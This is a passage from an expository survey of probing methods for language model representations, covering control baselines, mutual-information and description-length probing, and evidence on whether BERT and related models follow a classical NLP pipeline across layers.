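Another approach is to keep the real labels but give the probe poorer vectors. The simplest baseline is layer 0. Static word vectors, such as those from fastText, serve the same purpose but come from a separate model trained to give each word one useful vector. Both baselines show how well a probe can score from the words alone.

An untrained network is a different kind of baseline. It has the architecture of the real model, so it mixes information from neighbouring words, but its weights are random. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. They then ran edge-probing tasks on both versions, with these accuracies:

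| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

For dependencies, the untrained layer provides 9.4 of the 13.1 points that the trained layer gains over the embeddings (layer 0). Random weights still mix some information about nearby words into each vector, and the probe learns to decode it. For constituents, the untrained layer provides only 1.7 of the 10.5 points, so most of that gain depends on what ELMo learned. The two gains would have looked similar if the trained layer had been compared only with layer 0.

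*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, from theory and experiments, that random labels and random vectors are equivalent controls for choosing a probe, provided they are properly random.

### Why no layer knows more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation contains about a label, the natural measure is mutual information. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R its hidden states. Then

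I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where the entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Four equally common labels have an entropy of 2 bits. If the hidden states settle the label completely, the mutual information is also 2 bits.

The model computes R from S alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

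Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which means some function recovers S from R. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), so the two quantities must be equal. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. The same argument applies to every layer where the assumption holds. A rise or fall in a layer-wise curve must then reflect how easy the information is to extract, not how much of it the layer as a whole contains.

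Later work supports the assumption for autoregressive models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, after random initialisation and ordinary training, different prompts give different final vectors for the last token with probability one. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with identical vectors. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theory to each layer separately and found a few identical vectors, but only after rounding them to 4 bits per number. Neither proof covers masked models such as BERT.

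Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text from the hidden states of one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens in the model until the resulting vector matches the recorded one. It reconstructed every token of 100 prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. For an autoregressive model, this applies to the text up to the token in question. But their search runs the model many times, while a linear probe does a single matrix multiplication. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise argues that a unique answer always exists and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

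### The case for the most accurate probe

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly, but a probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from a representation that encodes the structure.

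They also object to control tasks, where the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns each word's label from training, or the most common label if the word is new. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. On the mislabelled company names, they reply that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe was more likely to mislead.

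Pimentel and colleagues used deep probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages, trying 50 configurations for each estimate. The entropy of English part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left 0.39, so context reduced the uncertainty by only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The gain for English dependency labels was 12%, the largest in any of the languages.

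In Basque, Finnish and four other languages, the estimated gain for part of speech was zero or negative. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word and so contains everything that a static vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the function needed from limited data. Even the strongest probes they could train therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract. They acknowledged that the field needed to define ease of extraction, and left that to others.

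### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead specify a set V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. In the notation above,

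H_V(T | R) = the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach given R

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy without access to R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can increase it, as decryption does for a human reader. Suppose that four labels are equally common and that the best linear probe leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty at layer 2 and 0.4 at layer 6. The linearly usable information rises from 1.1 to 1.6 bits. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, such a rise does not violate the data-processing inequality.

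Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Replacing each sentence with a unique arbitrary number would also preserve all the mutual information, but nobody would consider those numbers as useful as BERT's vectors. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing.

They also found a flaw in subtracting a baseline score. Suppose a layer encoded only those parts of speech that the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun in a given sentence. It would score worse than layer 0, because most words are unambiguous, and the subtraction would hide what it contributes. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe the baseline vector b as well:

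contribution of the layer = score(b and h together) − score(b alone).

The layer is then not penalized for lacking information that b already provides. In RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, ordinary baseline subtraction showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from layer 0 persisted much deeper. The correction made no difference for named entities and sentiment. A part-of-speech curve may therefore fall largely because word identity becomes harder to read from the later layers.

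Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original critics, also revised their position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They accept that the earlier analysis ignored the amount of training data, and they define information by what a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With very few examples, the learner can overfit BERT's high-dimensional vectors and predict worse than if it had ignored them. With unlimited data, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information if the probe can represent the true relationship, and usable information if it cannot.

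### Description length

Voita and Titov had already proposed a way to include the effort of learning in the score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. Without a model, n labels from K equally likely classes take n log₂ K bits, so 1,000 labels from four classes take 2,000. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 90%, that label can be sent in 0.15 bits instead of two. A probe that lets the sender transmit all 1,000 labels in 500 bits compresses them fourfold.

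The receiver doesn't have the fitted probe, so the cost of the probe must count too. The online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the last of S blocks:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

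Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks, and j runs over the labels in block i + 1. An invented example with two layers shows the effect:

| Labels sent | Labels used for fitting | Bits with layer A | Bits with layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 100 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | | 500 | 740 |

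On the last block, the probes on both layers use 0.2 bits per label, so the layers would score equally on an ordinary test at that point. But the probe on layer A needed far fewer examples to reach that level, and it compresses the labels by a factor of 4, compared with 2.7 for layer B.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Minimising the code length removes units that the probe does not need. For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each ended with 55 and 35 units, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

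Description length separates real structure from memorisation when accuracy does not. On ELMo's embeddings, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but its online code was longer for the control task (302,000 bits) than for the real one (173,000). Description length also shows a wider gap than accuracy between trained and untrained networks. For constituents, the code was about 570,000 bits for the trained first layer, 1,081,000 for the untrained one and 1,149,000 for the context-free embeddings, so the untrained layer barely improved on the embeddings.

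Measuring code length also made comparisons between layers more stable. Changing the random seed could change whether the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first or second layer, but the code for part of speech was consistently shorter for the first. For some other tasks, the better layer still depends on the type of code. For named entities and a test of relations between nouns, the variational code is shorter for the first layer, while the online code is very slightly shorter for the second.

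### Four verdicts on the same two layers

For part of speech in ELMo, the different measures give these results:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | Hewitt and Liang |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Hewitt and Liang |
| Online code, multilayer probe (lower is better) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits | Voita and Titov |
| Usable information beyond layer 0, linear probe | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | Hewitt and colleagues |

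Description length agrees with accuracy because it rewards anything that makes the labels easy to learn, including easily readable word identity, which selectivity penalises. Conditional probing comes closest to resolving the disagreement because it gives the probe the word's embedding at both layers. The first layer still leads, but by half as much as with ordinary baseline subtraction, which gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the other. The first layer probably makes part of speech slightly easier to read, but much of its apparent advantage came from word identity.

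### What simple and powerful probes license

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, give the usual reason for limiting a probe's power, which is that it should do badly on vectors without context and well on vectors with it. A linear probe's success also shows that the property lies along directions that one matrix can pick out. Attention begins by multiplying vectors by matrices too, so the next layer could in principle pick up the property just as directly. Even Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later computations can easily use.

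A failed linear probe shows only that the property is not available in linear form, or that the probe had too little data to find it. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers found the correct word for 93.9% of dependencies, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe. Some of that gap may be real structure that the bilinear probe cannot represent, but the multilayer probe's selectivity was only 1.9, so its higher score could also come from memorisation.

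A powerful probe is the right tool for estimating how much of a label is predictable from the vectors, and its success sets a lower bound on the information present. But it is poorly suited to locating a property, because a perfect probe would score the same on every layer that preserves the input. The ELMo results are consistent with this, since accuracy differed less between layers with the stronger probe. From the first layer to the second, dependency accuracy fell by 5.2 points with the bilinear probe and by 3.0 with the multilayer one. For part of speech, the stronger probe reduced the drop from 0.6 points to 0.3.

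It is therefore better to build a layer-wise profile with the same type of limited probe at every layer, and to state the limit in the claim, as in "linearly readable at layer 6" rather than "encoded at layer 6". No probe can show that the model uses the property, because that requires an intervention.

The number of hidden layers is a crude measure of a probe's power, since a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. *Pareto Probing* (2020) fits probes of many sizes and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting accuracy against complexity for these probes gives a curve for each representation. If one layer's curve is above another's throughout, the property is easier to read from that layer at every level of complexity, but if the curves cross, the ranking of the layers depends on the probe.

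## Does BERT follow the order of a classical language pipeline?

Before neural networks replaced them, many language systems worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another used those labels to parse the sentence, and later programs found names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. In 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reported that these properties become readable in BERT's layers in much the same order, although nobody had designed the network that way. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) still describes syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus about language models. Tests on other models and closer statistical analysis support only part of this account.

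### Eight tasks in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues ran edge probes for the six properties from part of speech to coreference, and for two more semantic tasks, proto-roles and relations. Proto-roles are attributes of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what was happening. Relations connect two nouns. For example, in a dataset sentence about a NASA mission that sends names into space, "names" is related to "space" as a thing to its destination.

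The expected layer shows where a probe gains most as it gets access to more layers, and the centre of gravity shows where a probe with all the layers puts its weight. For the 24 layers of BERT-large, the results were:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Named entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
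| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Tenney and colleagues summarised the order as part of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and then coreference. The expected layers fit this order well, except that named entities come before dependencies. The centres of gravity fit it less well, because relations and proto-roles have lower values than constituents, and dependencies have a slightly higher value than semantic roles.

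The values for relations and proto-roles are low because their mixing weights were close to equal, which puts the centre of gravity near the middle layer, not because BERT-large handles these tasks early. More generally, Tenney and colleagues found that syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network. They left open whether BERT has difficulty forming the right abstractions for the semantic tasks or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

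For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest mixing weights were on layers 9 to 20. In named entity labelling, for example, many names needed only one layer of context, which kept the expected layer low, but the score kept rising slowly in much higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains may come from fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation.

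BERT-base showed the same general order across its 12 layers, with each task concentrated at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large. This makes it unlikely that the order is an accident of one training run. But the two models share a training objective and training data, so this result doesn't show that other transformers would follow the same order.

### When a later layer changes an early label

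An order that holds on average can fail for a particular sentence. Tenney and colleagues tracked the probes' predictions across layers for ambiguous sentences they had selected. One was "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat". With only the lowest layers, the named-entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place. They report that by layer 2 or 3 the semantic-role probe consistently labelled "toronto" as the one being smoked. The entity label then changed from place to organisation, the correct label for a sports team, between layers 3 and 7.

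A strict pipeline would finish finding names before assigning roles, but here the role was clear first. A second sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes first labelled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and the entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5. Only in layers 6 to 9 did the probes identify "china today" as the one doing the blacking out. This order was closer to the classical one, but the part-of-speech label, supposedly the first step, still took several layers to settle.

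The predictions don't establish that BERT first computed the role of "toronto" and then used it to correct the entity label. They come from separately trained probes, and both could have changed because the same information about "smoked" and "playoffs" reached the vector for "toronto" over several layers.

### Surface, syntax and meaning in BERT-base

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion using ten tasks that each assign one label to a whole sentence. They described surface features in the bottom layers of BERT-base, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the top layers. The last column of the table lists all layers whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best.

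| What the probe predicts | Level | Best layer | Best accuracy | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Which word from a list occurs in it | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntax | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5–6 |
| Sequence of top-level constituents | Syntax | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntax | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
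| Number (singular or plural) of the subject | Semantics | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Number of the object | Semantics | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantics | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantics | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Semantics | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |

The surface tasks show a different pattern from the others. Accuracy at predicting sentence length fell from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, whereas the last layer of an untrained BERT still gave 90.9%. Training evidently causes the upper layers to replace information about sentence length with other information.

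There is no such boundary between syntax and semantics. Detecting swapped words, a syntactic task, works best in layers 9 to 12, later than identifying the number of the subject or object, which is classed as semantic. Of the semantic tasks, only detecting a replaced word clearly works best in the top layers. The grouping is also debatable, because tense and number are inflections, which many linguists would assign to morphology or syntax.

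Each probe also received only one vector per layer, that of a special marker at the start of the input. At layer 1, attention had not yet brought much information about the words to this marker, so the probe identified the right word from the list only 24.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% at layer 2. The early part of these curves therefore partly measures how quickly information reaches the marker.

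Jawahar and colleagues found that phrase type, a syntactic property, was clearest at the bottom of the network when they used the vectors of the words themselves. They grouped 3,000 phrases by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups with the phrase types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.38 at layer 1 and fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 upwards. Whether syntax is clearest in the middle layers thus depends on which syntactic property researchers test and which vectors they use.

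### Dutch and multilingual BERT

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order holds outside English. They probed BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT-base, and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The four tasks were part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference, all in Dutch.

BERTje and multilingual BERT both showed roughly the same progression as English BERT. For part of speech and dependencies, the mixing weights had nearly the same profile on a Wikipedia dataset as on a dataset of news articles. The largest weights were on layers 5 to 9, always earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT has to start converting its vectors back into specific word fragments sooner because its vocabulary covers so many languages.

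For the simplest task, part-of-speech tagging, they then trained a probe on each of the 13 layers of both models, counting layer 0. All 26 probes were right on the same 85% of the test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, scores varied by part of speech. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose for about six layers and then mostly held steady. Nouns were easy to identify in early layers, while scores for verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

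Probes of BERTje labelled the Dutch adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly in the first layers, mistook it for a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and labelled it correctly again in the top layers. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word resembles a proper noun in meaning, so the middle layers may represent that resemblance more strongly than its grammatical class. Even a single step of the supposed pipeline is not confined to one layer. The researchers recommend combining layers instead of extracting features from the one with the best overall score.

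### XLNet and ELECTRA

Dutch and multilingual BERT, like the original, are trained to fill in masked words. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with two models that are trained differently. XLNet predicts the tokens of a sentence in a random order, so it can use context from both sides of a token. ELECTRA is trained to detect which words in a sentence have been replaced by a smaller network.

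Mixing weights are a poor basis for such a comparison. An earlier study had concluded from them that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's embedding vectors are far smaller than those of its other layers, which could by itself explain their large weight. They therefore probed each layer separately and measured how well it compressed the labels, using the online code. All three models have 12 layers. Compression was highest at these layers:

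| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Named entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |

In all three models, dependencies peak later than semantic roles, the reverse of the pipeline order. The margins are small, though, with BERT compressing the semantic-role labels by a factor of 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8. Coreference peaks late in every model, but in XLNet its compression barely changes between layers 5 and 9, so the exact peak layer is not very informative.

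Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that linguistic information is concentrated earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much it compresses the labels. For dependencies, their scores give averages of about 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA, so the shifts are less than one layer. ELECTRA's average is higher because its top layers retain more information, not because its peaks are later. Only its coreference peak is later than BERT's. At layer 12, ELECTRA still compresses the dependency labels by a factor of 13.6, compared with 11.1 for BERT and 7.3 for XLNet.

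The models' different training objectives are a plausible explanation. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict specific words in their final output. ELECTRA is trained to classify whether each word fits its context, so grammar and meaning remain useful through its last layers. The models also differ in architecture and other aspects of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

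### Distance between the words

The properties also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. The expressions in a coreference example may be a dozen words apart, while many grammatical relations link neighbouring words. If distant words take more layers to connect, coreference would appear in later layers even if semantic properties did not otherwise require them.

Jawahar and colleagues had already found signs of this within a single property. Their probe predicted whether a masked verb should be singular or plural. When no misleading noun stood between subject and verb, the two were 1.5 words apart on average, and accuracy rose only from 90.9% at layer 1 to 95.7% at layer 8. With four misleading nouns, the average distance was 13.3 words. Accuracy then started at 20.0%, far worse than guessing between the two options, and rose to 48.9% at layer 9. The harder examples gained much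 more from the upper layers.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested the effect on the pipeline itself. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first token of its spans to the last. For a single name, this is the length of the name. For a dependency, it includes both words and everything between them. They probed BERT-base on all of Tenney and colleagues' tasks except part of speech, seven in total. They trained each probe on examples of all lengths, then computed its expected layer separately for lengths of 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 or more.

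As they admitted longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. A comparison between tasks therefore depends partly on how many long examples each dataset happens to contain. An invented case shows how this can reverse an order:

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
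| Task A | 3 | 6 | 90% | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 |
| Task B | 4 | 7 | 10% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3 |

Task B comes one layer later than task A for both short and long examples, but its average is 1.4 layers earlier because most of its examples are short. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The averages hold only if short and long examples gain equally from the added layers. If long examples gained more, they would count for more in the expected layer.

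To remove the effect, Slobodkin and colleagues calculated the natural direct effect, which gives both tasks the same mixture of lengths:

NDE(A → B) = Σ_c [E(B, c) − E(A, c)] · P(c | A)

Here E(B, c) is the expected layer of task B for examples of length c, and P(c | A) is the share of task A's examples that have this length. In the invented case, the result is 0.1 × (4 − 3) + 0.9 × (7 − 6) = 1, which correctly places task B one layer later than task A.

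The correction greatly changed the gaps between some pairs of real tasks. One gap grew more than fiftyfold, by 1.24 layers, and another shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. Some pairs changed order. Part of the change may come from the correction's formula, which counts all examples equally, whereas the ordinary expected layer gives more weight to examples that gain more.

The order can reverse for real tasks as it does in the invented case. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of lengths. But if all the dependency examples had lengths of 9 or more and all the named entities had lengths of 3 to 5, dependencies would appear to come later. Similarly, constituents had a lower expected layer than semantic roles in every range, but would have a higher one under an extreme mixture of lengths.

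In both of these pairs, the syntactic task comes first when context length is held constant, as the pipeline predicts. Differences in context length may also explain why named entities came before dependencies in BERT-large, contrary to the textbook order. The effect of context length therefore casts more doubt on the method behind the pipeline claim than on the claim itself.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by giving each task its own mixture of lengths. In one ranking, semantic roles and relations both come before named entities. The order is therefore unstable, but it is far from arbitrary, because even these extreme mixtures allow fewer than 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings.

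Context length is also an imperfect measure of how much context an example needs. The name "toronto" has minimal context length because it is a single word, but its correct label depends on the words "smoked" and "playoffs". Long distances may also be part of what makes coreference a different kind of task. The natural mixture of lengths is appropriate for finding which layers resolve coreference in ordinary text, but controlling for length matters when claiming that coreference comes late because it concerns meaning.

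### Random seeds, sentences and token positions

Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the two original studies with statistical tests. They numbered Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks by level (1 for surface, 2 for syntax, 3 for semantics) and compared these numbers with the best layer for each task. The agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated rankings), was 0.60 for all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Some differences between layers were also tiny. For tense, layers 6 to 11 were all within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

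Tenney and colleagues' expected layers correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but their centres of gravity correlated with it only weakly (r = 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). Niu and colleagues also found that gains were concentrated in a few layers for tasks early in the pipeline and spread more evenly for later tasks. This unevenness correlated with the order almost as strongly as the expected layers did (r = −0.87).

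Spreading the gains over more layers raises the expected layer by itself. If every layer of BERT-large contributed equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though the improvement began at layer 1. In fact, the largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. The high expected layers for semantic tasks may therefore mean that BERT builds up semantic information over many layers, not that it starts later. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit a pipeline and parallel processing of surface, syntactic and semantic information equally well.

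They designed a probe called GridLoc to look beyond layers. At each layer, GridLoc learns a set of weights over the tokens of a sentence and forms their weighted sum. It then learns weights over the layers and combines these sums into one vector:

v = Σₗ bₗ Σᵢ aₗ,ᵢ hₗ,ᵢ

Here hₗ,ᵢ is the hidden state of token i at layer l, aₗ,ᵢ is that token's weight within the layer, and bₗ is the layer's weight. A small classifier predicts the label from v. GridLoc's weights can vary between sentences, while the mixing weights in Tenney and colleagues' probe are the same for every sentence.

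Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks, using 20 random seeds to vary the probe's starting weights, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each seed. The surface tasks again relied on lower layers, while syntax and semantics were hard to separate. Across all runs, Kendall's τ was 0.50 with the surface tasks and 0.13 without them.

The preferred layer also varied between sentences and between seeds. On the task of detecting swapped words, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. Many sentences had their highest weight on layer 12 with the first seed, but not with the second. In one run on the replaced-word task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round.

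This instability makes a single run's layer weights weak evidence of where BERT encodes information. The weights can vary even if BERT is organised, because a probe can often use either of two neighbouring layers equally well, and its random starting point may determine which one gets more weight.

The choice of token was much more stable. In most sentences, GridLoc put its highest weight on the same token at every layer, usually one with an obvious connection to the task. For tense, this was the verb or the fragment with its past-tense ending. For the subject's number, it was the subject noun, and for swapped words, it was the words that were out of place.

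Tree depth was the exception, because the tokens with the highest weights changed from layer to layer. On average, prepositions received their greatest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues could not explain how this helps to predict tree depth. But the probe used these words at different layers even though they differ only in part of speech, which is supposedly a single early step in the pipeline.

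### The part of the claim that survives

DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer autoregressive model with 671 billion parameters, shows a similar mixture of order and overlap. Acevedo and colleagues studied it mainly by comparing sentence vectors rather than by training probes. They paired about 2,000 English sentences with sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each sentence with a paraphrase. They then measured how far sentences with similar vectors also had partners with similar vectors, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours match).

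When the researchers kept the tokens' vectors in order, the score for sentences with the same grammar stayed above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. Meaning thus emerged later than grammar, without replacing it. The early match in grammar may partly reflect how easily parts of speech can be read from individual words. The test also used only sentences of ten words or fewer.

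Information about syntax and meaning was also partly separable. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar and removed the direction of this average from each sentence's vector. This lowered the best accuracy of a linear probe for the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%. Removing a direction for meaning, obtained by averaging the vectors of translations into six languages, left that accuracy at 85% but lowered the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among their three closest matches from 85% to 66%. A pipeline that turned syntax into semantics would not need to keep both available in the same layers.

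BERT follows the classical order only roughly. Probes can read surface features and properties that depend on a word and its neighbours from early layers, while results for coreference and other properties that need more context keep improving over more layers. This tendency appears in English, Dutch and multilingual BERT, and for coreference also in XLNet and ELECTRA. It is weakest for the order of dependencies, named entities and semantic roles, where the classical pipeline is most specific. That order changes with the measure of depth, the mixture of context lengths and the model.

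The evidence does not support the idea that BERT completes one analysis before starting the next. Most of the properties improve together from the first layer, and labels for individual words can change after supposedly later decisions are clear. These studies show at which layers a probe can read each property, but they do not test whether BERT computes semantic roles or coreference from the syntax in its lower layers. One property can become readable after another without depending on it.

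## Where sentence structure is easiest to read

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe to test whether a layer's vectors encode the dependency tree of a whole sentence, which edge probing cannot show. In a dependency tree, every word except the main one is linked to the word it depends on.

### The structural probe

A table of distances between words is enough to describe a tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so the pairs at distance 1 are the links. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that explains the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the sentence, "store" is next to "was", but in the tree it is four links away, while "chef" is one link away from "was".

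Hidden states contain much besides syntax, so the plain distance between two of them need not match the tree. The probe first multiplies each hidden state h by a matrix B, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, and then takes the squared distance:

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The same B has to work for every sentence. Fitting chooses the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

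where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and d_T is the tree distance. A sentence of n words has n² pairs, and dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating.

A minimum spanning tree algorithm turns the predicted distances into a tree. It adds the shortest link between words first, then the next shortest, skips any link that would close a loop, and stops when all the words are connected. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the true links that appear in this tree, ignoring each link's direction and type.

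In "Mary pushed the boy", "Mary" and "boy" depend on "pushed", and "the" depends on "boy". The mapped distances in this table are invented.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance after B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary–pushed | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mary–the | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Mary–boy | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| pushed–the | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| pushed–boy | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| the–boy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

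The errors add up to 1.5. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so this sentence contributes 3.0/16, or about 0.19, to the loss. The algorithm picks the–boy, then Mary–pushed, then pushed–boy. All three links are correct, so the UUAS is 100%, although none of the distances is exact. If the distance for pushed–the had been 1.2, the algorithm would have picked that link instead of pushed–boy, and the UUAS would have been 67%. That tree joins each word to the next, so linking neighbouring words without using any grammar gets two of the three links right in this sentence.

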